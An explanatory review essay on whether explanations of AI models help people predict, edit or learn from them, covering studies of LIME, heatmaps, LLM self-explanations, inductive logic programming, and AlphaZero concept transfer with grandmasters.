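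A *counterfactual explanation* gives a changed version of the case that would have had a different output. The lender might tell the neighbour that it would have refused him if his sister hadn't offered to be his guarantor. To find such an explanation, Hase and Bansal generated many variants of a case, kept those that flipped the output, and chose the one with the fewest edits. The neighbour learns one way he could have lost the loan, but not that a missed payment would also have lost it.

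Language models can also explain their own answers, either by writing out steps before answering (*chain-of-thought* reasoning) or by justifying the answer afterwards (a *post-hoc* explanation). Either kind can read well without matching the computation that produced the answer. Sun therefore distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to that computation from its plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) and its utility (whether it helps them do what they want to do). Prediction tests measure utility for one purpose, so an unfaithful explanation could still do well on them.

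### The first controlled tests

Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The five were LIME, which explains an output with a simple weighted sum; Anchor, which finds a short rule that nearly always gives the same output as the model; prototypes; counterfactuals; and a combination of the other four. One set of models classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

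Before seeing any explanations, people correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% for personal records. LIME raised accuracy on the records by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. In the other nine combinations of method and data, the change ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 5.3, and none was clearly different from zero. If no method worked, at least one of the ten comparisons would still show a result as strong as LIME's about 13% of the time, so LIME's gain could be due to chance. The other combinations may also have effects that the study couldn't detect. For example, the combined explanations raised accuracy on reviews by 3.8 points, but the interval ran from a loss of about 7 to a gain of about 15.

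One of the reviews shows how a local explanation can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Hase and Bansal then replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's output changed to negative. LIME had started from a value of 0.91 and given each of the original words a weight below 0.04, so anyone who trusted those weights would have expected the review to stay positive. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after people had seen explanations.

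Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. For personal records, the combined explanations averaged 5.1, although they raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants were more likely to predict correctly when they rated an explanation higher. For film reviews, they estimated that the difference in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 was somewhere between a 2.9-point fall and a 5.2-point rise. Asking people which explanations they find helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations improve their predictions.

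Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, suspected that predicting outputs was too hard a test for people who had seen only a few examples. They added an easier one: editing a text to make the model less confident in its output. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with almost 90% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. Participants guessed the model's output for each review, then had three minutes to edit the text, watching the model's confidence change as they typed. They could rephrase the review, for example by changing "My husband and I" to "We", but could not change what it said about the stay.

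The study had 173 participants, who each spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They saw explanations only during training, and only after guessing the output. One model was BERT, a neural network for processing text. Some groups saw explanations from LIME or from integrated gradients, another method for scoring words. Others saw explanations from a surrogate model, a weighted sum of words that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. Its output matched BERT's on 88% of a large set of reviews. One group also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each output.

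| Explanation of BERT during training | Outputs predicted correctly | Outputs flipped in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the surrogate | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Highlights and word lists from the surrogate | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

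No explanation clearly improved prediction, but people who had seen the word lists flipped two and a half times as many outputs as people who had seen none. About one in five of their edits in the test used a listed word. Integrated gradients had helped people flip outputs during training, but this advantage disappeared once the highlights were removed.

Editing requires less knowledge than predicting. Someone who has learned that "My" and "family" count towards "fake" knows which way an edit will push the model. To predict the output, they also need to know how every other word in the review counts and whether the total passes the threshold. People with the word lists had gained some understanding of BERT but couldn't reproduce its decisions, just as the weather forecaster knows that drier air would weaken a storm but can't calculate what the storm will do.

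Arora and colleagues found much the same with a transparent model, another weighted sum of words. This time the highlights showed the model's actual weights. People who saw them predicted 54.5% of outputs correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who didn't, though they lowered the model's confidence slightly more in the test. The highlights were faithful, so people presumably struggled because there were too many words to remember.

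Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found a case where explanations worked much better. Their 1,150 participants studied images alongside a model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. Each person saw only one kind of heatmap or none, so differences between groups couldn't come from seeing the same images twice. Another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image but contained no information about the model.

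One model was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last of three sessions, people trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84.1% of its outputs, compared with 62.9% for people who saw none. Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy with explanations by the accuracy without them to get a utility score, which here is 0.841/0.629, or about 1.34. Over all three sessions, the six heatmap methods scored between 1.06 and 1.34 for this model. For a model that identified leaves, they scored between 1.05 and 1.13. On a set of everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, no method scored above 1.00.

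The husky model may have been easier to predict because a person who notices that the heatmap keeps marking the background can sum up the model in a few words. A model's mistakes on everyday photographs may have no common cause that can be stated so briefly. Colin and colleagues also found that standard computed scores of faithfulness did not predict when the heatmaps would help. Measures of how complex a heatmap was, and of how hard it was to tell what it was highlighting, were better predictors.

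### How correct does an explanation have to be?

The heatmap methods that Colin and colleagues compared also differed in how they looked, so their results can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues isolated it in a March 2026 study of wavy line graphs, after registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They used no actual AI and placed the peak or valley that decided each graph's class themselves, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap should highlight.

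The researchers varied how correct the heatmaps were by sliding the highlighted stretch sideways, so that it overlapped the peak or valley by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. All the heatmaps had the same colours and the same amount of noise, and each person saw only one level of correctness. People practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

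| Correctness of heatmaps | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who stated the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness than at 100%. Dividing this by the typical spread of individual scores, about 19 points, gives an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.76, which is fairly large. At 55% correctness, accuracy was 16.5 points lower than at 100% (*d* = 0.87). Going from 85% to 70% correctness lowered accuracy by 8.1 points (*d* = 0.51), but going from 70% to 55% lowered it by 1.9 (*d* = 0.15), and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 10 points or more at that step.

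The remaining comparison, between 85% and 100%, was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points (0.31), but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Developers therefore can't use this result to decide whether it's worth making a fairly good explanation slightly more faithful.

Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well. With fully correct heatmaps, some people scored high and the rest scored close to chance, but when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. This suggests that people either found the pattern or didn't, and that below some level of correctness hardly anyone found it. The group with fully correct heatmaps did better than chance by the seventh practice graph, while the other groups' averages never clearly rose above chance during practice.

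A heatmap covering 70% of a peak was almost useless. This may be because half of a peak looks like a slope, and the graphs were full of random slopes. The misplaced part of the highlight also covered an irrelevant stretch of the graph. Every group saw heatmaps of some kind, so we can't tell from the study whether the poor ones merely failed to help or drew people's attention away from the right place. The study also tested only one kind of error. Real methods can go wrong in other ways, such as highlighting the same irrelevant region every time, which people might learn to ignore.

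### Predicting outputs without being able to state the rule

Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the AI's pattern, so their study allows a comparison of how well each person predicted the AI and how well they described its rule. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test graphs correctly. Someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of doing that, so luck is unlikely to account for more than one of them. Yet only 12 of the 23 described the rule correctly. Nine described a different pattern, such as an overall trend, and two reported no pattern.

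Stating the rule was a much better sign that someone could predict. Of the 14 people in this group who stated it, 12 got at least 16 graphs right. A researcher who only asked people for the rule would have missed almost half of the good predictors, while one who only counted correct predictions would have credited 11 people with a rule they could not state.

The 11 come close to comprehension in the strict sense, which requires people to reproduce a model's decisions but doesn't require them to describe those decisions. Marta could at least recite her rule for checking part numbers, even though she didn't know its purpose. Some of the 11 may have had nearly the right idea but described it badly. For instance, someone who wrote that the line "goes up in the dark part" might have been looking for peaks, but a strict reader could think they meant a trend.

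Stating the rule did not guarantee good predictions either. With heatmaps that were 85% correct, more people stated the rule, 17 of 51, but only 8 of those 17 predicted at least 16 graphs correctly. Some of the other nine may have known that the AI looked for peaks and valleys but misread graphs where the heatmap was slightly out of place. Others may have received credit for mentioning peaks in passing.

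These people all predicted the model's output with the help of heatmaps, which stayed in view throughout the test, with a new one for every graph. Even someone who knew the rule perfectly needed the heatmap to find the right peak among many similar ones. People had to remember how to read the heatmaps. The test also began straight after practice, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone would have remembered the rule a week later.

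### A language model's account of itself

People have to work out a rule for themselves from a heatmap, whereas a language model can state one in plain English. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth (January 2026), tested whether this helps. It used yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People saw a question and the answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question. Later they did this again, but could also see GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

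The 28 student volunteers predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them, a gain of about 14 correct answers across 700 changed questions. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent suggests that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than 40% of the time. The volunteers were also answering the same questions for a second time, which might have helped a little. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

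There were seven kinds of changed question. Language models wrote three of these kinds freely, and for those the explanations made almost no difference. Explanations helped most when Hong and Roth added background facts to the question, raising people's prediction accuracy from 76% to 82%. People did worst when the new question reversed an assumption in the original. For example, GPT-4 answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The changed question asked whether they could if someone altered them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. On questions like this, people correctly predicted 36% of GPT-4's answers without explanations and 40% with them. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so people must have had consistently wrong expectations about how GPT-4 would respond to such changes.

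Participants' comments help explain the mixed results. Explanations were useful when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations didn't help when the new question changed a condition they didn't cover. They could also mislead. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

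The study gives little support to the idea that reading a language model's explanations lets people predict its behaviour well. An explanation of one answer is a sample of the model's behaviour, and people still have to guess which other answers it applies to. But the study included only 28 people and one model, so it can't rule out a modest benefit, and newer models may give better explanations.

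### When language models take the test

Hong and Roth also gave the test to two language models. On average, the explanations raised the score of the weaker one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. Both gains are far larger than the two points people gained, but much of the difference comes from the scoring. People had to answer every question, whereas the language models had the option of not guessing, which counted as a wrong answer.

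Without explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 56.6% of the questions in one typical condition and got 84.3% of those right, for an overall score of about 48%. With explanations, it answered 91.4% and got 88.2% of those right, for an overall score of about 81%. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from answering more often, because the score would have risen to 77% even if accuracy on answered questions had stayed at 84.3%. If the model had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its score would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain about half as large as the one reported.

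*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth's June 2026 follow-up, used only language models as predictors. Three small models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Giving GPT-5 mini a model's chain of thought raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 points. Highlighting the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, while highlighting single words made almost no difference. Post-hoc explanations added only 3 to 4 points. When another language model rewrote the highlighted evidence in more fluent prose, the gain was about 2 points, so fluency did not account for the explanations' usefulness.

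Much of what the predictor learned from the chain of thought was about the passage rather than the model. Hong and Roth used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers. The average gain was 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the 24.0-point gain in predicting Llama 3 itself. For example, reading in a chain of thought that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine" helps to predict any competent model's answer to a question about that office. A predictor that gains in this way has learned to solve the task, which helps with prediction but doesn't show how one model differs from another.

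Researchers use language models in these tests mainly to save money. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on their study of 173 people. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, compared many ways of explaining a model through concepts, which are groups of related words that stand for patterns inside the network. They ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, models, explanations and other settings with GPT-4o mini for about $7. Colin and colleagues had spent only about $50 to test one method in one scenario, but at that rate 24,560 tests would cost more than $1.2 million. Human studies are also sensitive to superficial details of how researchers present an explanation. Poché and colleagues hoped that cheap approximations would show which explanations deserve a proper test with people, and cited earlier work in which tests with language models and with people had led to similar conclusions.

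In September 2026, Poché and colleagues reported in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the language models in such tests can largely bypass the explanations. They propose that a model asked to predict a classifier mostly just classifies the text itself. This would account for the high scores that language models reached without seeing any explanation. It also fits several other results:

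- Adding examples or explanations to the prompt often left the predictions unchanged.
- On one set of film reviews, the predictions matched the correct label almost every time, even though the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases.
- Explicitly asking the language model to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.
- Explanations of very different quality earned the same score. In a task with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both averaged 71.2%.

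Explanations did help three of the four language models in the study a little, mostly where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so Poché and colleagues don't conclude that the models didn't use the explanations. The models were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason step by step before answering. Larger models might better follow the instruction to simulate, or might be even better at finding the right answers themselves and rely even less on the explanations.

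A person might take the same shortcut with film reviews, but not with Baer and colleagues' graphs. An explanation that adds nothing for a language model could therefore still help someone who knows less about the task. A long chain of thought could also help a language model but not a person, who would have to remember it.

In the January study, people and language models answered some of the same questions. The language models' yes-or-no predictions matched the people's about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. On questions that reversed an assumption, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people only about a third of the time. A language model's score on such a test is evidence about how that model uses an explanation. To claim that the explanation helps people, a researcher would have to show that people who see it predict the same cases better than people who don't.

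## Can people learn from a model and keep what they learned?

A person who can predict a model's outputs has learned something about the model. It is harder to learn *from* the model, which means being able to do its task without it. Donald Michie's ultra-strong criterion, the highest of his three criteria for machine learning, requires this. As Muggleton and colleagues restate them, a system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. The ultra-strong criterion adds that people must do better after learning from the machine than after studying the data alone.

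Suppose nobody at Marta's warehouse knew how the part numbers worked, and a program learned to spot wrong ones from past orders. The program meets the weak criterion if it catches more wrong numbers after 1,000 orders than after 100. It meets the strong criterion if it also prints the rule about tripling the second and fourth digits. It meets the ultra-strong criterion only if Marta reads the rule and then catches more wrong numbers than a colleague who studied the same orders without seeing the rule.

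Most machine learning aims only at the weak criterion. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to show that a system met the ultra-strong criterion, which they thought was because there was no way to measure comprehension. Their definition of comprehensibility made such an attempt possible. But researchers have mostly tested people soon after the lesson, so there is much more evidence about whether people learn from a model than about whether they remember what they learned.

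### Family relations under other names

Muggleton and colleagues work on inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. Their first experiment studied what makes such rules easy to apply. The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a course in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each student answered seven questions about each of four programs, which defined the relations grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor but called each relation *p*.

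A learning system can write a shorter program by adding an *invented predicate*, a relation it wasn't given. Without one, the program for great-grandparent needs eight rules, one for each combination of fathers and mothers across three generations. With an invented predicate that means "parent", it needs three. One rule defines a great-grandparent as a parent of a parent of a parent, and the other two define a parent as a father or a mother. But readers see only a label such as *p1* and have to work out what it means.

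Some students saw the familiar words "father" and "mother" in the rules, and others saw *q1* and *q2*. Students who saw the familiar words scored higher on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, at about 1.6 questions out of seven (*p* = 0.03). Invented predicates did not help in general. The best sign of a benefit was for great-grandparent, where they save the most rules. There, among students who saw unfamiliar labels and had not yet tried to name the relation, scores were about 1.6 questions higher with the invented predicate, but this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.09).

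Students who could say what *p* meant did much better than those who gave it a wrong name.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (out of 7) | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Ancestor was the hardest, although its program is short. The program defines an ancestor as a parent, or a parent of an ancestor, so a reader has to apply the same lines again for each generation. Ancestor also came last for everyone, so some students may just have been tired.

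Finding the right name for a relation probably saves work, because a student who has it can ignore the program. In a pilot study at Imperial College London, some students wrote names beside the labels before answering, without being asked. But telling students to think of a name first did not generally raise their scores, so being able to name a relation may be more a sign of comprehension than a cause of it.

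A student who recognises "grandparent" also has almost nothing new to remember, so the family programs are a poor test of whether a machine can teach people something they didn't already know.

### A rule that students could not find by themselves

In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. They gave 43 students a list of substances with coded names that showed which substances turned into which others through two kinds of reaction. The students also saw examples of pairs that were "exothermic" and pairs that were not. Under the hidden rule, a pair was exothermic if the first substance turned into the second in two steps, using either kind of reaction at each step. For example, *ac* turns into *ag*, and *ag* turns into *an*, so *ac* and *an* are an exothermic pair. Getting from *ab* to *aq* takes three steps, so that pair is not exothermic.

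Twenty-two students tried to work out the rule from the examples. Thirteen wrote one down, but only one student got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions. They then read the four-line rule that a system called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and averaged 5.24 on a second test. Another 21 students did an unrelated task instead of searching for the rule, then read Metagol's rule and averaged 4.33. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 could be due to chance, so searching for the rule first may not have helped students apply it.

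Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The size of the gain depends partly on how they scored the test. Five questions had two possible answers and two had four, so guessing every time would average 3 out of 7. Students who had seen only the examples scored below that, presumably because they often chose "don't know", which counted as wrong. Some of their later gain may therefore come from choosing "don't know" less often. Leaving out the student who found the rule also made the examples look slightly less useful, since including that student would raise the first average from 1.76 to 2.0. Both groups that had read the rule still scored well above 3.

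These students had a good background in logic, and the experiment took about 20 minutes. They learned to apply a rule they could hardly have found alone, but like Marta, they had no idea why it might be true. In this case there was nothing more to know, because the researchers had made up the chemistry.

### When explanations make players worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues asked whether a machine's explanations could also harm learning. They began by testing university students, German middle-school pupils and online workers on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and found no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

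The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding every territory on one island or three territories with the same resource. Each territory corresponds to a square in noughts and crosses, so the same strategies work, but few people would notice.

A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a *pair*, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In noughts and crosses, where X is the player to move, the rules are roughly as follows:

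- **To win in one move:** complete a line.
- **To win in two:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **To win in three:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and choose it so that you can then win in two.

Suppose X has the top-left corner and O has the top-middle square. X takes the bottom-left corner, which makes one pair, and O has to block at middle-left. X then takes the bottom-right corner. This makes two pairs, one along the bottom row and one on the diagonal, so X wins next turn.

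A player who remembers only "make a pair" might start with the bottom-right corner instead. O then blocks in the centre, which gives O a pair in the middle column. X has to block that pair and no longer has a forced win.

Ai and colleagues analysed the results of 58 online participants whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Everyone learned what a pair was, practised on nine positions and saw which moves were correct. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules. Nobody had the explanations during the final test of 15 positions, five for each length of win.

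The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins. On two-move wins, people who had seen them did better than people who had practised without them (*p* = 0.028). On three-move wins, people did worse after seeing them (*p* = 0.005). The evidence for harm is stronger. With three comparisons, a cautious researcher would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the three-move result would meet it.

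Participants also described their strategies in writing, and nobody in any group gave a high-quality description of how to win in three moves. Ai and colleagues think people had learned only part of the rule. That would explain how reading a correct rule could make them play worse, since someone who had never seen the rule would have kept looking at the whole board.

### The cognitive window

To explain these results, Ai and colleagues propose that a machine's rule has to fall within a *cognitive window* to help people. It must be short enough to learn and take less mental effort to use than what they would do without it.

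They measure the difficulty of learning a rule by how many possible rules a learner would have to search through. The most that a group of people can manage is

*B* = *mⁿ* × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of lines that everyone in the group can comprehend, *m* is the number of templates for a line, *p* is the number of relations that can fill the slots in a template, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a line. Each line has one slot for its conclusion and up to *j* for its conditions. The game had four templates, two relations and at most two conditions per line, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible lines. A two-line rule is therefore one of 32² = 1,024 possibilities, and a four-line rule is one of about a million. The rule for winning in three moves has seven lines when written out in full, so it is one of about 34 billion.

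Ai and colleagues estimated from the written answers that the online participants could manage a rule of about two lines, and a small group of university students about four. A seven-line rule is too long for either group, and the researchers predict that such a rule will do harm.

They measure the effort of *using* a rule by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind. A noughts and crosses board counts as ten, one for each square and one for the board itself. Thinking of a single move takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question of where to go, 21 for the answer, which includes the board before and after the move, and 1 for finishing. Looking several moves ahead therefore soon takes a lot of effort. Counting pairs takes less because a player can do it on one board without imagining every reply.

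| Position | Is the rule short enough to learn? | Does it save effort? | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | Yes | No | None detected |
| Win in two | Yes | Yes | Better play |
| Win in three | No | Yes | Worse play |

The theory fits all three results, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four lines from the same experiment they used to test the theory. A stronger test would measure the limit in one group and use it to predict which rules will harm people in another. It's also unclear why the number of possible rules should matter to someone who can read the right one. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn by searching through hypotheses even when they have an explanation. A simpler theory, that people forget parts of long rules, would make much the same predictions here.

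Effort also depends on experience, since a practised player sees two pairs at a glance.

### Teaching the parts first

If a rule is too long to learn at once, a teacher can break it up. Ai, Langer, Muggleton and Schmid tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with online participants with no programming background. Participants had to arrange fruit by weight using a balance scale that compares two pieces at a time.

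An efficient method is *merge sort*, which builds up longer and longer rows that are already in order. To merge two such rows, a person compares the lightest remaining fruit in each, moves the lighter one to a new row, and repeats. To sort six fruits with weights 4, 6, 5, 2, 3 and 1, they would proceed as follows:

1. Merge neighbouring fruits into the rows 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3.
2. Merge the first two rows into 2–4–5–6.
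3. Merge this row with 1–3 to get 1–2–3–4–5–6.

This takes nine comparisons, while comparing every fruit with every other would take 15.

Some participants practised merging before sorting, and others practised sorting first. In each group, some saw explanations of merging that the researchers had produced from a learned program, and others saw only examples. Nobody saw an explanation of sorting.

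The researchers scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one. A perfect answer scores 1. The order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, in which only the 6 is out of place, scores 0.657. A fully reversed order, from heaviest to lightest, scores 0.5, since the person has probably just misremembered the direction.

People who learned merging first were better at sorting. Some also rediscovered divide-and-conquer strategies like merge sort, sorting small groups and then combining them. The researchers could identify these strategies because they recorded which fruits people compared, as well as the final order. Those who had also seen the explanations of merging adapted their strategies and performed better as a result.

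The order of teaching could matter because learning to merge first leaves less to learn about sorting. In the researchers' notation, a sorting rule takes five lines from scratch but only three for someone who can already merge. Improving at sorting this way is also harder than applying a learned rule to new cases. The explanations covered only merging, so people had to apply what they learned from them to a task that nobody had explained.

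### How to find a chess idea inside AlphaZero

Unlike Metagol and MIPlain, DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero does not produce rules that people can read. It learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from it that would be new even to the world's best players.

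Schut and colleagues started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines its search had considered. At every step of a line, the network represents the position as thousands of numbers. They looked for a set of weights on these numbers, with as many zeros as possible, that would give the chosen line a higher weighted total than the worse lines at each step. For example, if one number was always much larger in the chosen line, a weight on that number alone would be enough. They call such a set of weights a *concept*, and they illustrate it with other positions where the same weights separate good play from bad.

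Most of the concepts they found were useless for teaching, so they applied two filters:

- **Teachability:** They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. A useful concept had to improve its play more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
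- **Novelty:** They checked whether they could reconstruct a concept's weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between human grandmasters. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and about 17 of those would pass the second. Passing both doesn't guarantee that people can learn a concept, because the student was another version of the same program. The novelty score shows only that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than the human games in the sample, so some human may already have had the idea.

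### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

Schut and colleagues then tested four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts without AlphaZero's help. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw a name or description of any concept, so they had to infer them from examples.

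| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published article gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits the percentages and the number of puzzles in Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment.)

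One concept involved provoking a small weakness and later making a sacrifice. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, tempting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, but the pawn's advance has left Black's king more exposed. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever", and went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four new ones.

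Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't give an ordinary standard error below about 0.32 across 13 concepts. The gain might still be significant, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show a gain about one time in 18.

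A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The puzzles came from positions where AlphaZero's move was often surprising. After seeing a dozen answers, a player might have learned only to distrust the natural move, which would help with any puzzle chosen this way. In the thesis, Schut acknowledges that the players were tested only on concepts they had studied, so they may have learned something more general about how chess engines play. Schut doubts this effect was large, because top players already work with engines all the time, and adds that such learning would also be valuable.

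That is a fair defence of the training's usefulness, but it doesn't support the claim that players learned particular concepts. Schut and colleagues used a better comparison for their computer students, training some on random positions instead of a concept's examples. They could test people similarly by mixing puzzles from studied and unstudied concepts in the final test. If players improved equally on both, they would have learned a general habit. Repeating the test a month later would show whether they had kept what they learned.

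Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, they didn't comprehend AlphaZero in the strict sense, since they still chose a different move in more than half of the final puzzles. However, the scores may understate what they learned. Schut noticed that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on these puzzles but then played something else, perhaps because they were more used to other strategies.

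## Why do people think they comprehend a model when they do not?

Most people who read an explanation of a model never take a test afterwards, so they have to judge their own grasp of the model, and they tend to overestimate it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, by contrast, were tested on new puzzles, and their scores showed what they had learned.

Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with everyday things, using a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism,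 read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. People rated themselves lower after writing explanations than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta).

Shallow knowledge is often good enough. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) describes people as having skeletal expectations about how things work and being able to judge and rely on what others know. For example, someone with a broken zip can take it to a repairer. The illusion of understanding matters more when nobody else will check.

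### Why writing it out exposes the gap

Most people can say that a zip's two rows of teeth lock together when the slider goes up. They can rate how well they understand a zip without checking whether they know how the slider makes the teeth lock. Writing an explanation requires them to describe that step, and many find that they can't.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four reasons Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. First, people overestimate how well they will remember what they can currently see. Omar can answer any question about the loan rule while he has the card, and may mistake this for knowing the rule. Second, people mistake naming the parts of a system for knowing how the parts work together. Third, they have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, so they don't notice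 that theirs is incomplete, whereas someone who can't name the capital of Peru notices at once. Fourth, they get little practice at explaining complicated things.

Asking people how well they understand something can mislead them. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, not how the radio waves work. Similarly, people who rate their understanding of a device may be rating how well they can operate it.

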